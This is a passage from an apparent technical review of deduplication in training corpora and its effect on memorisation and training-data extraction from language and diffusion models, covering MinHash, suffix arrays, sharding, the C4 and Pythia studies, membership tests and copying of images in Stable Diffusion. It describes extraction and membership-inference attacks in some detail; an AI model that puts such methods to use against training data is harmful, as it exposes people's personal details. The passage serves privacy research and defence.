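| Beam (November 2026) | document | hash, MinHash, edit distance | identical; high edit similarity |

Dolma 3's minimum of 500 bytes is roughly 80 English words, well above the 50 tokens that Lee and colleagues used.

### How much text comes out

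C4 and RealNews had both already been deduplicated when Lee and colleagues examined them, so these figures count only what earlier methods had missed. MinHash with the edit check marked 3.04% of C4's documents and 13.63% of RealNews's as near-duplicates. Substring removal deletes no whole documents but removed more text, 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews. The two methods overlap heavily, since 77% of the C4 documents that MinHash removed also shared a 50-token run with another document. Either method alone cut the copied output of a model trained on C4 about tenfold.

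The most repeated text found in C4 was the wedding-design sentence, with 61,036 copies. Paragraph hashing presumably missed it because the paragraphs containing it differed elsewhere. Another 61 copies were in the validation set, which researchers hold back to test a model, so a model that had memorised the sentence would score higher than its ability warranted.

Substring removal had much less effect on the One Billion Word benchmark, a dataset of single sentences from news commentary. It removed 0.76% of the tokens, although MinHash had flagged 4.86% of the sentences. About 90% of the sentences are shorter than the 50-token minimum, so substring removal misses even exact copies of them.

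Raw web data can be highly repetitive. For *Olmo 3*, exact hashing removed 67% of the web documents, MinHash removed 23% of the remainder, and the suffix-array step then cut 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents. By contrast, the Polish corpus lost only 418 of its 298,102 documents, mostly repeated scans of the same book or newspaper. However, a later check of 2,944 documents found 180 with at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus. A document-level test misses such cases because a chapter and the whole book share few 5-grams relative to the size of the book.

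### Splitting a corpus leaves copies behind

A suffix array for trillions of tokens is too large to build in one piece, so developers usually split the corpus into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each one separately. This misses copies that are in different shards.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a study from Tencent, worked out how many copies survive. Suppose that a passage has C copies, that the program assigns each one at random to one of N shards, and that it deletes a passage wherever it finds two or more copies in the same shard. A given copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land elsewhere. Each of them does so with probability 1 − 1/N, so the expected share of copies that survive is

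(1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

With 100 shards, 99% of a passage's copies survive if it has two copies, 37% if it has 100 and 0.7% if it has 500. Rare repeats are therefore almost all kept, and moderately common passages can end up with more copies than very common ones, since about 37 of 100 copies remain but only about three of 500.

The result depends on the assumption that the program deletes every copy it finds together. Lee and colleagues describe cutting the passage from only one of two matching documents, and the version for *Olmo 3* deliberately retains one copy. If each shard keeps one copy, the expected number that survive is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^C), which changes the picture for common passages:

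| Copies in the corpus | Left if shared copies all go | Left if each shard keeps one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 37 | 63 |
| 500 | 3 | 99 |

Sharding leaves a lot of repetition in real corpora. *DataComp-LM* rebuilt the RefinedWeb pipeline with 16 shards and found that a MinHash pass over the whole result would have removed another 45% of the documents. The same pass would have removed nothing from the official RefinedWeb release, which was apparently processed in one piece. It would have removed 85% of DCLM-Baseline, but that figure reflects both sharding and a difference in method, because that corpus was deduplicated in 100 shards with a Bloom filter, which defines duplicates differently from MinHash.

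Developers with enough computing time can avoid the problem by comparing every pair of shards. Öhman and colleagues did this for most of their Nordic languages, which took 36 runs for the nine Swedish shards, and then merged the clusters. Hashes make the problem easier to avoid, since many machines can count identical hashes across a whole corpus. But the program must first split the text at fixed points such as line breaks, so it misses repeats that begin or end anywhere else.

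### Why developers keep some repeats on purpose

Most developers choose deduplication methods by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks, and less strict methods often produce models that score higher than the strictest ones do. If memorisation were the only concern, the obvious goal would be to remove every repeat.

Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once. This cut the data from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, but models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on data with no deduplication. The team then examined a 2013 snapshot that had lost about 90% of its text in this run. A model trained on a deduplicated version of the deleted text did better than one trained on the surviving text, which included more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and turn up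 in later crawls, so deleting anything with a copy elsewhere removes the best pages from an old snapshot.

The FineWeb team deduplicated each snapshot separately because this left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. A page that stayed online throughout can therefore appear in the dataset up to 96 times.

They also tried lighter global methods on top of this. Keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8% of the tokens. Deleting only repeated lines of ten or more words, and dropping documents left with fewer than three sentences, removed 85%. Matching runs of three lines removed 80.9%. Models trained on any of these versions were worse than models trained on the separately deduplicated snapshots.

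Developers have since found ways to control the repetition more precisely. *Olmo 3* deduplicated aggressively, then repeated documents from the best-rated groups when assembling the training mix. *FineWeb2* (2025) recorded how many copies each surviving document in its multilingual corpus originally had, so that this count could be used later to decide how often to repeat it.

Wang and colleagues use a rule to decide how many copies of a repeated piece of text to keep. Their program splits documents at paragraph, line and sentence ends into pieces of at least 32 characters, replaces numbers such as dates and prices with a placeholder, and counts identical pieces across the whole corpus. Even after document-level MinHash deduplication, line-length pieces that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% of the text. In the samples the team read, the very common pieces were mostly menus, copyright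 notices and other site boilerplate, while pieces with two to four copies included quotations and ordinary paragraphs. Long repeats were more often templates or wholesale copying, and short ones were often titles or common phrases.

The rule therefore retains more copies of pieces that are short or rare. It borrows the survival formula above, with N now simply a setting (100/3 in the final version). For a piece with C copies and a length of L characters,

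copies kept = 1 + (C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1) − 1) · max(0, 1 − L/512), rounded up.

The method keeps all four copies of a 64-character line that occurs four times, but only 12 copies if the line occurs 33 times. It keeps six copies of a 300-character paragraph that occurs 33 times. It keeps one copy of any text that is at least 512 characters long or occurs several hundred times.

A model trained on data cleaned this way averaged 52.90 across eight benchmarks, compared with 52.14 when the program kept exactly one copy of each piece and 52.79 with a sharded suffix array. The 0.11-point lead over the suffix array is too small to mean much. The 0.76-point lead over the one-copy version is better evidence for keeping some repeats, though it is also small.

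Heavy repetition in training data can harm a model's general performance. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data in which 10% of the tokens came from a small pool of repeated documents. The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, around 155 for the largest model, which then performed only as well as a model trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computation. For larger models, the damage peaked at fewer repeats. All the models were small and the copies were exact and complete, so these numbers may not apply to commercial training.

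None of these choices takes memorisation into account, and they tend to keep the kind of text that holds contact details. The rule by Wang and colleagues keeps up to a dozen copies of a short line. The program also deletes repeated text only in runs of at least 100 characters, to avoid breaking documents into fragments. A 60-character line with somebody's name and email address, standing alone between two original paragraphs, would stay in every document that contains it, even if there were 500.

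## What deduplication does to extraction from language models

Researchers can measure the effect of deduplication by training the same model twice, once on the original data and once on the deduplicated data, and comparing how much each version copies. Large models are expensive to train, so several studies share the same two sets of paired models. Deduplication cut copied output roughly tenfold in the models trained on C4 but changed it very little in the Pythia family.

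### Retraining on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters, similar in design to GPT-2. They trained one on C4 as its makers released it, one on C4 after removing near-duplicate documents with MinHash, and one on C4 after removing repeated passages with a suffix array. Each model went through its own dataset about twice. The team then generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from each model without a prompt, and worked out what share of the tokens lay in runs of at least 50 that appear word for word in the training data:

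| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The study by Lee and colleagues is known for a tenfold reduction in copying, which is a rounded figure. Substring removal cut copying 14-fold after one pass through the training data and ninefold after two, while MinHash cut it tenfold and then sixfold. During the second pass, copying fell in the original model and rose in the deduplicated models. Some of this change may be chance, because the study trained only one model of this size on each dataset.

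MinHash had a large effect even though it removed only about 3% of C4's documents. The regeneration curve helps explain why. A model's unprompted copying comes mostly from the most repeated passages, which make up a small part of the text.

The test ignores copied runs shorter than 50 tokens, however, and those are exactly the repeats that substring removal leaves in place.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether training on deduplicated data made the models worse. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The original and deduplicated models did about equally well on new C4 text with no copies in the training data. The deduplicated models did worse only on test documents with a near-copy in the original training set, where memorisation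 gives the original model an unfair advantage.

Language models can do much better on test sentences that have a near-copy in their training data. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model trained on the One Billion Word benchmark, has a perplexity of 10.11 on such sentences and 23.58 on the others.

On Wikipedia text, substring removal improved the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points, although the model had trained on fewer tokens. For comparison, small models that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 1 point. Deduplication therefore does not seem to reduce general ability, at least by this measure. Lee and colleagues did not test for other drawbacks. They point out that credit lines are often repeated across documents, so substring removal could delete the attribution and leave the text it belongs to.

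### When the attacker supplies the beginning

Copying is far more common when the model receives the start of a training document. Lee and colleagues prompted the three models with the first 32 tokens of documents and checked whether the output closely matched the true continuation (edit similarity above 0.8). When the prompt came from a training document with duplicates, the original model reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

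The models trained on deduplicated data reproduced training documents less often than the model trained on the original C4. But they still reproduced documents that had duplicates in that dataset more often than documents that had none. Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed to remove this tendency entirely. Some of the difference may arise because repeated web text tends to be formulaic.

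*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested the same three models more strictly, requiring them to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. It grouped the sequences by how many times each occurs in the original C4. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained after substring removal reproduced 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the original model. This threefold drop is well outside what chance would produce, but much smaller than the tenfold drop in unprompted copying.

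Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies in the original data and made no difference above that. Sequences with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer. The paper attributes this to copies that the deduplication programs missed. Another possibility is that some of these sequences are easy to guess, as the blank-space sequences were for T5.

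Surprisingly, the most repeated sequences remained extractable from models that had become much less likely to copy text unprompted. Deduplication may make a model much less likely to begin a passage unprompted but still able to continue it when given its opening, either because one copy remained or because slightly altered copies were not removed. No experiment on these models tests this explanation directly. If it is right, deduplication protects better against accidental copying than against an attacker who already knows the surrounding text.

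### The 400-character choice

Kandpal and colleagues tested the first of these threats on a larger scale. They generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, one on the original data and one after substring removal. They then counted the distinct 400-character sequences in the output that also occur in the training data. The count fell from 1,427,212 for the original model to 68,090 for the deduplicated one, a 21-fold reduction.

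The 400-character length is important for interpreting this result. Kandpal and colleagues used 100 characters in most of their other experiments, but chose 400 here because the deduplication program had removed only repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, and they wanted to make sure they weren't looking for shorter ones.

The choice makes sense for testing whether the program worked, but 400 characters is about 65 English words, while a phone number has 10 to 15 characters and an email address perhaps 25. If a model put a thousand real phone numbers into otherwise original sentences, neither count would rise. The 21-fold reduction is therefore strong evidence about long passages but no evidence about short personal details.

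Kandpal and colleagues also asked how easily an attacker could pick out the copied text. From each model they took 25,000 copied sequences and 25,000 new ones, and scored three membership tests on how well they separated the two groups:

| Membership test | Original model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the model's probability with the size of the compressed text | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Compares it with the model's probability for the same text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
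| Compares it with the probability from a second, smaller model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Two of the tests became much weaker, and the third hardly changed. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few sequences a deduplicated model still copies are unusual in some way, which would make them easier to recognise. The models' results are not strictly comparable, because each model copied different sequences.

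A score of 0.87 overstates the danger, because copies are rare in real output and deduplication makes them even rarer. If deduplication cuts the share of copied sequences from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, a million sequences will contain about 50 copies, but a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of new text will still raise about 1,000 false alarms.

### Pythia

The second set of paired models is larger and covers more sizes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one on the Pile and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, using MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.87. Deduplication cut the dataset from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion.

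Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile went through all of it once and about 45% of it a second time. The models trained on the original Pile did not quite finish one pass, because the Pile is 334 billion tokens long under Pythia's tokenizer.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted language models with the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile had memorised 1.62% of its sequences. Models trained on the deduplicated data memorised only a slightly smaller share.

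Even that small difference may overstate the benefit. Each percentage is a share of the model's own training data, so a memorised passage with forty copies in the original Pile can count forty times. Removing 39 of those copies lowers the percentage even if the model can still produce the passage.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by counting distinct passages. The nine open models they tested, each with five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts, included four from the Pythia family:

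| Model | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, original Pile | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, original Pile | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

The deduplicated models copied slightly more at both sizes, but the number of distinct passages they copied differed by only about 3%, so deduplication probably made no difference here. *Leak It* (2026) likewise found no measurable reduction for personal identifiers.

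These percentages should not be compared directly with those from the C4 models, because the studies count copied text differently. For GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues report that more than 5% of the output was copied, while Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report 0.160%. The second study excluded highly repetitive matches, such as blank space and lists of numbers, which may explain much of the gap. Comparisons between two models in the same study are safer.

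### Did the extra pass cancel the benefit?

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the additional half-pass through the data may have offset the benefit of deduplication, and *Leak It* raises the same concern about its own result. This is reasonable, since repeating a dataset shows the model everything in it again, but it is unclear whether the effect is big enough to do that.

Rough arithmetic suggests that repeating part of Pythia's training data could hide a halving of copied output, but not a tenfold cut. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes about tripled the rate at which a model regenerates training text. If that holds for Pythia, the 45% of the data that came up twice would be regenerated three times as often and the rest at the normal rate, giving an average of 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 1 = 1.9 times the rate after a single pass.

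The second pass might have a stronger effect than this, because it may not repeat the same training sequences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) explains that Pythia's training software joins shuffled documents together and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so the same documents may be divided differently the second time. A second pass may therefore be closer to an extra copy in a different place. Under the third-power rule, an extra copy would raise regeneration eightfold, which gives an average of 0.45 × 8 + 0.55 × 1 ≈ 4.2. Even an increase of this size would leave a clear benefit if deduplication had worked as well on the Pile as it did on C4.

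In the C4 experiments, the deduplicated models copied 22% to 40% more after their second full pass over the training data than after the first, but still far less than the original model.

The studies above compared the finished models. A better test would compare the two versions of a Pythia model after 207 billion tokens, when the deduplicated version has just finished its first pass through its training data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues saved a copy of each model about every 2 billion tokens, partly so that others could make such comparisons.

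Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues do provide an indirect check. They wanted to know whether partly trained models could forecast what the finished model would memorise. For this they measured how much of the text that the finished 12-billion-parameter model had memorised was already memorised at earlier stages. The deduplicated model finished its first pass after about 101 million of its 146 million training sequences, between the first two rows here:

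| Training sequences so far | Original Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| 105 million | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| 126 million | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The stage at 85 million sequences accounts for a slightly larger share of the final total for the deduplicated model than for the model that had no second pass. If the second pass had caused the deduplicated model to memorise a lot of new text, this share would be unusually small. The comparison does not measure how much each model memorised, so it is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that the extra pass had much effect.

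### Why the Pile may differ from C4

If the extra pass is only part of the explanation, the rest probably lies in which text deduplication removed. The amount removed is evidently a poor guide to the benefit, since copying fell tenfold when MinHash removed about 3% of C4's documents but barely changed when it removed almost a third of the Pile.

One reason may be that the makers of the Pile deliberately repeated some of its sources to give them more weight in training. Much of the removed text may therefore have had only two or three copies. Models rarely regenerate text repeated so few times, so removing the extra copies would eliminate many tokens but prevent very little extraction.

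Heavily repeated passages can survive deduplication inside documents that otherwise differ. Eichin and colleagues studied sequences whose 32-token endings still occur more than five times in the deduplicated Pile, and which Pythia models trained on that dataset reproduce exactly. A software licence at the top of thousands of different programs could remain, for example, because the programs as a whole are not near-duplicates.

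This explanation is conjecture, and it doesn't easily explain the results on C4, where MinHash also worked on whole documents but cut copying almost as much as substring removal did. However, the makers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, which may have left fewer passages of this kind for MinHash to miss.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that deduplicating the Pile brought no clear gain on standard benchmarks, in contrast to several earlier studies. They suggest that the earlier gains may have depended on the poor quality of the original datasets. Developers therefore cannot assume that deduplication will bring the same benefits on every corpus.

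### Predicting which text a model will memorise

Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not a model would have memorised it. An alternative is to predict which sequences a model will memorise and remove only those, but this has proved difficult for models trained from scratch. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues hoped to use small models, which take less compute to train, to predict what larger ones would memorise. However, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised only 55% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. The figure was 54% for the versions trained on deduplicated data.

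Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, had more success with fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the developer controls them. They fine-tuned three small models (Pythia, Qwen and Llama) on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources, ranging from web pages and books to chats and the Enron emails. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given a 50-token prompt, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, and ignored any sequence the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

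They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into groups, to recognise the memorised sequences from measurements taken on the model before fine-tuning. These included how far the text can be compressed, the probability the model assigns to it, and how much a single training step on the sequence improves the model's prediction of it. To ensure the classifier was not just detecting repetition, they removed exact and near-duplicate sequences from the data they used to train and score it. For the Pythia model, the classifier scored between 0.900 on chats and 0.999 on books, where 0.5 is chance.

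The experiment shows that memorisation remains predictable when the analysis excludes obvious repetition. It does not show what a model memorises after deduplication, because the duplicates stayed in the fine-tuning data.

Borkar and colleagues then used the predictions as a defence. They ranked the sequences by predicted risk, removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters again. As a control, they also removed 10% at random. The table gives the share of sequences the model memorised:

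| Source of the data | Full data | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| General web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

Removing the flagged sequences raised perplexity on new text from the same source by at most 1.6%. Scores on five common benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points.

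Repetition still contributed to what the models memorised. Borkar and colleagues matched memorised sequences with others the model had found about equally easy to learn, and counted how often the eight-token runs in each ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical sequences, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised endings and 35 for the rest. In one group of chats, it was about 5,100 and 105. The Enron emails were an exception with the Pythia model, probably because many share headers and disclaimers. When the team counted 32-token runs instead, the memorised emails did have more overlap.

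This is a correlation, but it matters for deduplication because the usual programs look for repeats much longer than eight tokens. A sequence can have no near-duplicate in the data and still consist largely of fragments that occur thousands of times.

Across Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the share of memorised sequences by about 2.5 for chats, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for general web pages. A classifier trained on the smallest model could predict what the largest one would memorise, scoring 0.965 on web pages and 0.909 on code, but only 0.734 on chats.

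The method is weakest on the kind of data most likely to contain personal details. In a test on fresh data with the Pythia model, the riskiest 1% of sequences included 94.6% of the memorised web pages but only 7.2% of the memorised chats. The team could not run this test on the Enron emails because the first round of fine-tuning had used the whole collection. Like the C4 and Pythia studies, the experiment counts only long exact copies, so it would not count a case where the model reproduced somebody's phone number and then got the next word wrong.

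## Duplicate images, captions and copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models copy repeated images much as language models copy repeated text, but duplicate images are harder to find because a repeated photograph usually has different pixel values on each site that shows it, while a repeated sentence keeps the same tokens. The photograph's caption often differs between sites too, and captions have a large effect on copying.

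### Finding duplicate images

The simplest deduplication method compares web addresses and captions. According to a study of diffusion models by Nasr and colleagues, many makers of image datasets do only this, so a photo hosted on two sites stays in the data twice. Comparing file hashes finds copies that match bit for bit. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that about 500 million of the two billion images in LAION-2B, the web dataset behind Stable Diffusion, are exact file duplicates. Almost a third of the dataset consists of near-duplicates.

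Comparing file hashes misses copies that a site has resized, recompressed or cropped, because each of these changes almost every number in the file. To find these copies, software has to measure how similar two pictures are.

The usual way is to have a neural network turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. For two embeddings a and b,

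similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction. The developer picks a cut-off and treats any pair above it as duplicates.

Nasr and colleagues compared images using embeddings from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values and its CLIP embedding has 512 numbers, so comparing embeddings takes about 1,500 times less work than comparing pixels. This reduction matters because the 160 million training images form about 13 quadrillion pairs.

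Other teams prefer SSCD, a network built to recognise copied images. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, chose it because it had detected copying better than CLIP in their earlier work. They treated training images as nearly identical above a similarity of 0.7, and generated images as likely copies above 0.5. A lower cut-off catches copies that have been altered more, but also removes pictures that merely look alike. Each network has its own scale, so cut-offs for different networks are not comparable.

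Comparing a generated picture with a training image pixel by pixel can miss a copy. When Webster did this, a slightly different crop was enough to hide a copy that was obvious to the eye.

### Extracting photographs from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues selected the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data because the model was most likely to copy these. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures per prompt, or 175 million in total.

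The test for a copy relied on the random noise from which each picture starts. Different noise normally leads to a different picture, so a prompt that keeps producing the same one has probably triggered a memorised image. The program compared the 500 pictures for each prompt with one another, and flagged the prompt if at least ten of them were all nearly identical. It measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

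distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where the sum runs over all d pixel values. Unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds scored as close on this measure. The program therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two tiles that matched worst, so two pictures counted as identical only if every part of them matched.

The team then compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 within a distance of 0.15. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same measure. Inspecting the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye raised the total to 109. So even among the most-duplicated images, the team recovered only about one in 3,000.

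Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, though 100 copies are only about one in a million training images. The search covered only heavily duplicated images, so this does not show that extraction requires 100 copies.

In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person. The rest were mostly products for sale, logos and posters. When prompted with only the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, the model returned a nearly exact copy of her Wikipedia portrait. The caption in the training data was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", so an attacker does not always need the full caption.

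Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images in its training data. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion. The comparison exaggerates the difference, however, because Imagen's top 1,000 images are a more heavily duplicated selection than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion.

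Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract unusual images that occurred only once in the training data. They measured how far each image's CLIP embedding lay from its 1,000 nearest neighbours and targeted the images that lay furthest away. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, and deduplication could not have protected these because each was already unique in the training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater size, longer training and smaller dataset.

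### CIFAR-10 before and after deduplication

Retraining Stable Diffusion is expensive, so Nasr and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs of animals and vehicles. They first trained 16 models, each on a random half of the images, and generated about a million pictures. Unrelated pictures of blue sky can look nearly identical, so a fixed distance could not reliably identify copies. The team instead counted a picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training image than to its other closest matches in the training set. By this test, the models had reproduced 1,280 training images, or about 2.5% of the set.

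Nasr and colleagues then removed 5,275 images that a standard tool rated as more than 0.85 similar to another one, retrained, and again generated about a million images. They extracted 986 training images, 23% fewer than before. They write that this is not a substantial drop, but they still recommend deduplication and expect it to help more on large web datasets, where they saw a stronger link between repetition and extraction.

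The 986 images were extracted even though near-duplicates had been removed from the training data. This is probably because the dataset is small, and a model that trains on so few images many times can memorise some of them even if each appears only once in the dataset. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

Planting copies in the training data shows the effect of repetition more clearly. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on data in which 64 images occurred between 2 and 800 times. The model generated 50,000 pictures, and 16,605 of them were copies of one of those 64 images. If the planted copies were added to the original 50,000 images, the 64 images accounted for about a fifth of the training data but a third of the output.

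In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images to a set of 10,000 photographs, with 1 to 32 copies of each added image, and generated 100,000 pictures from each of two models. An added image appeared in the output only when the set contained about eight or more copies of it. This was true of both ordinary photographs and images unlike the rest of the set, such as coloured handwritten digits.

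However, a model can memorise an image without reproducing it in its output. López Amado and colleagues tested for this by repeatedly applying the model's noise removal to a training image at a fixed noise setting, without adding new noise. A memorised image stays unchanged, while other images drift away from the original. They call the highest noise setting at which an image stays unchanged its critical scale. By this measure, the model had memorised many of the coloured digits from a single copy, while ordinary photographs needed about eight copies. The test flagged 88% of the training digits that never appeared in the output, at a threshold that flagged 5% of digits left out of the training data.

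Nasr and colleagues inserted random-noise canaries into CIFAR-10, and some reached the highest possible exposure after being inserted only twice. Unusual images seem to need fewer copies to be memorised, even if models rarely generate them without a prompt.

### Why duplicates are memorised while the rest generalises

The best possible noise remover for a fixed set of training images has a known formula. Given a noisy picture y and noise level σ, its output is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

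output(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to mᵢ · exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Here mᵢ is the number of copies of image i, and the weights add up to 1. An image gets more weight the closer it is to y and the more copies it has. As the noise level falls towards zero, one image gets nearly all the weight, so a model that followed this formula exactly could produce only training images.

Real models create new pictures because they only approximate the formula. Researchers have not settled why the approximation leads to good new pictures. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, list the limited size of the models, the training procedure and the architecture as proposed explanations, and find that nobody yet understands how these interact. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, study the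 role of model size by comparing the training loss of a model that stores its data with that of a model that generalises. The point where the two losses cross predicted the size at which their own models, trained on synthetic and image-like data, began to memorise.

A single model can memorise repeated images and generalise from varied ones. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple denoising network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit has a column of weights, one for each pixel value in an image. The proof assumes that the training data fall into clearly separated groups, some made up of copies of one image and others of many different images. Training then has a stable solution in which each repeated image gets its own column, while the other columns capture what the varied images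 have in common.

With the usual penalty on large weights set to zero, the column for x is x divided by √(|x|² + σ²), where |x|² is the sum of the squared pixel values. When a noisy picture y activates that unit alone, the output is

x · (x · y) / (|x|² + σ²)

which is always a brighter or darker version of x, whatever the noise. A short calculation from the same formulas shows why repetition matters. If x makes up m of the n training images, giving it a column instead of ignoring it lowers the average training loss by (m/n) · |x|⁴ / (|x|² + σ²). Ten copies therefore make the column worth ten times as much to the model.

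The proof covers a much simpler network than Stable Diffusion. It shows that such a solution exists, but not that training must reach it. However, Zhang and colleagues found matching signs in real models. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes a memorised image, a few internal units respond very strongly, whereas a new image produces a more even response. A detector based on this difference scored 0.987 at separating 500 memorised images from 500 others, where 0.5 is chance.

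López Amado and colleagues add an explanation for the unusual images. For an image that makes up a small share θ of the data and lies at distance d from its only neighbour, they show that the ideal noise remover has a critical scale of about

d / √(2 ln(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles this figure, while doubling the copies from 1 in 10,000 images to 2 in 10,000 raises it by only about 4%. A picture unlike any other can therefore be memorised from very few copies. But how often it appears in the output depends on its share of the data, which is why the single digits were not seen there.

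Models also treat training images differently from new ones even when they don't copy them. According to *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026), the gap between a model's errors on training images and on new images grows as training continues, whether or not the model generates copies.

### Captions as keys

Captions help to explain how 100 copies among 160 million images can be enough. López Amado and colleagues point out that, in the formula for the ideal noise remover, a caption changes the weights of the training images much as extra copies would. If only one picture has a certain caption, that caption gives it almost all the weight, however small its share of the whole dataset.

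Somepalli and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They searched 8 million LAION images with SSCD and kept about 50 groups of at least 250 near-duplicates each. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model copied pictures only from groups whose captions were also alike. Webster likewise found that images the model copied exactly were more likely than other heavily duplicated images to appear repeatedly with the same caption.

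Somepalli and colleagues tested the effect directly by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on two small datasets, one of 10,000 LAION images and one of ten kinds of object. They repeated some of the images, either with the same caption each time (full duplication) or with each copy given one of 20 captions written by a captioning program (partial duplication). To measure copying, they scored each generated image by its SSCD similarity to the closest training image and took the 95th percentile of those scores.

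Repeating images with the same captions (full duplication) increased copying, but repeating them with varied captions (partial duplication) did not. With varied captions, copying fell as the images were repeated more often, though image quality also dropped moderately. Somepalli and colleagues compare a caption to a key that retrieves a specific image from the model's memory. When one image has 20 captions, the model does not learn to tie it firmly to any of them.

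The wording of captions also affects copying. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image", because it cannot single out any picture. It was higher when each image had its own string of random words, and highest when each had its own accurate description. Developers can't simply drop descriptive captions, because they make good training data for other purposes.

These experiments used a pretrained model fine-tuned on small datasets, so the size of the effect may differ when a model is trained from scratch. They do suggest varying the captions of repeated images as a second defence. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2024) treats repeated images, repeated captions and very specific prompts as causes of copying, and describes image deduplication alone as a limited improvement.

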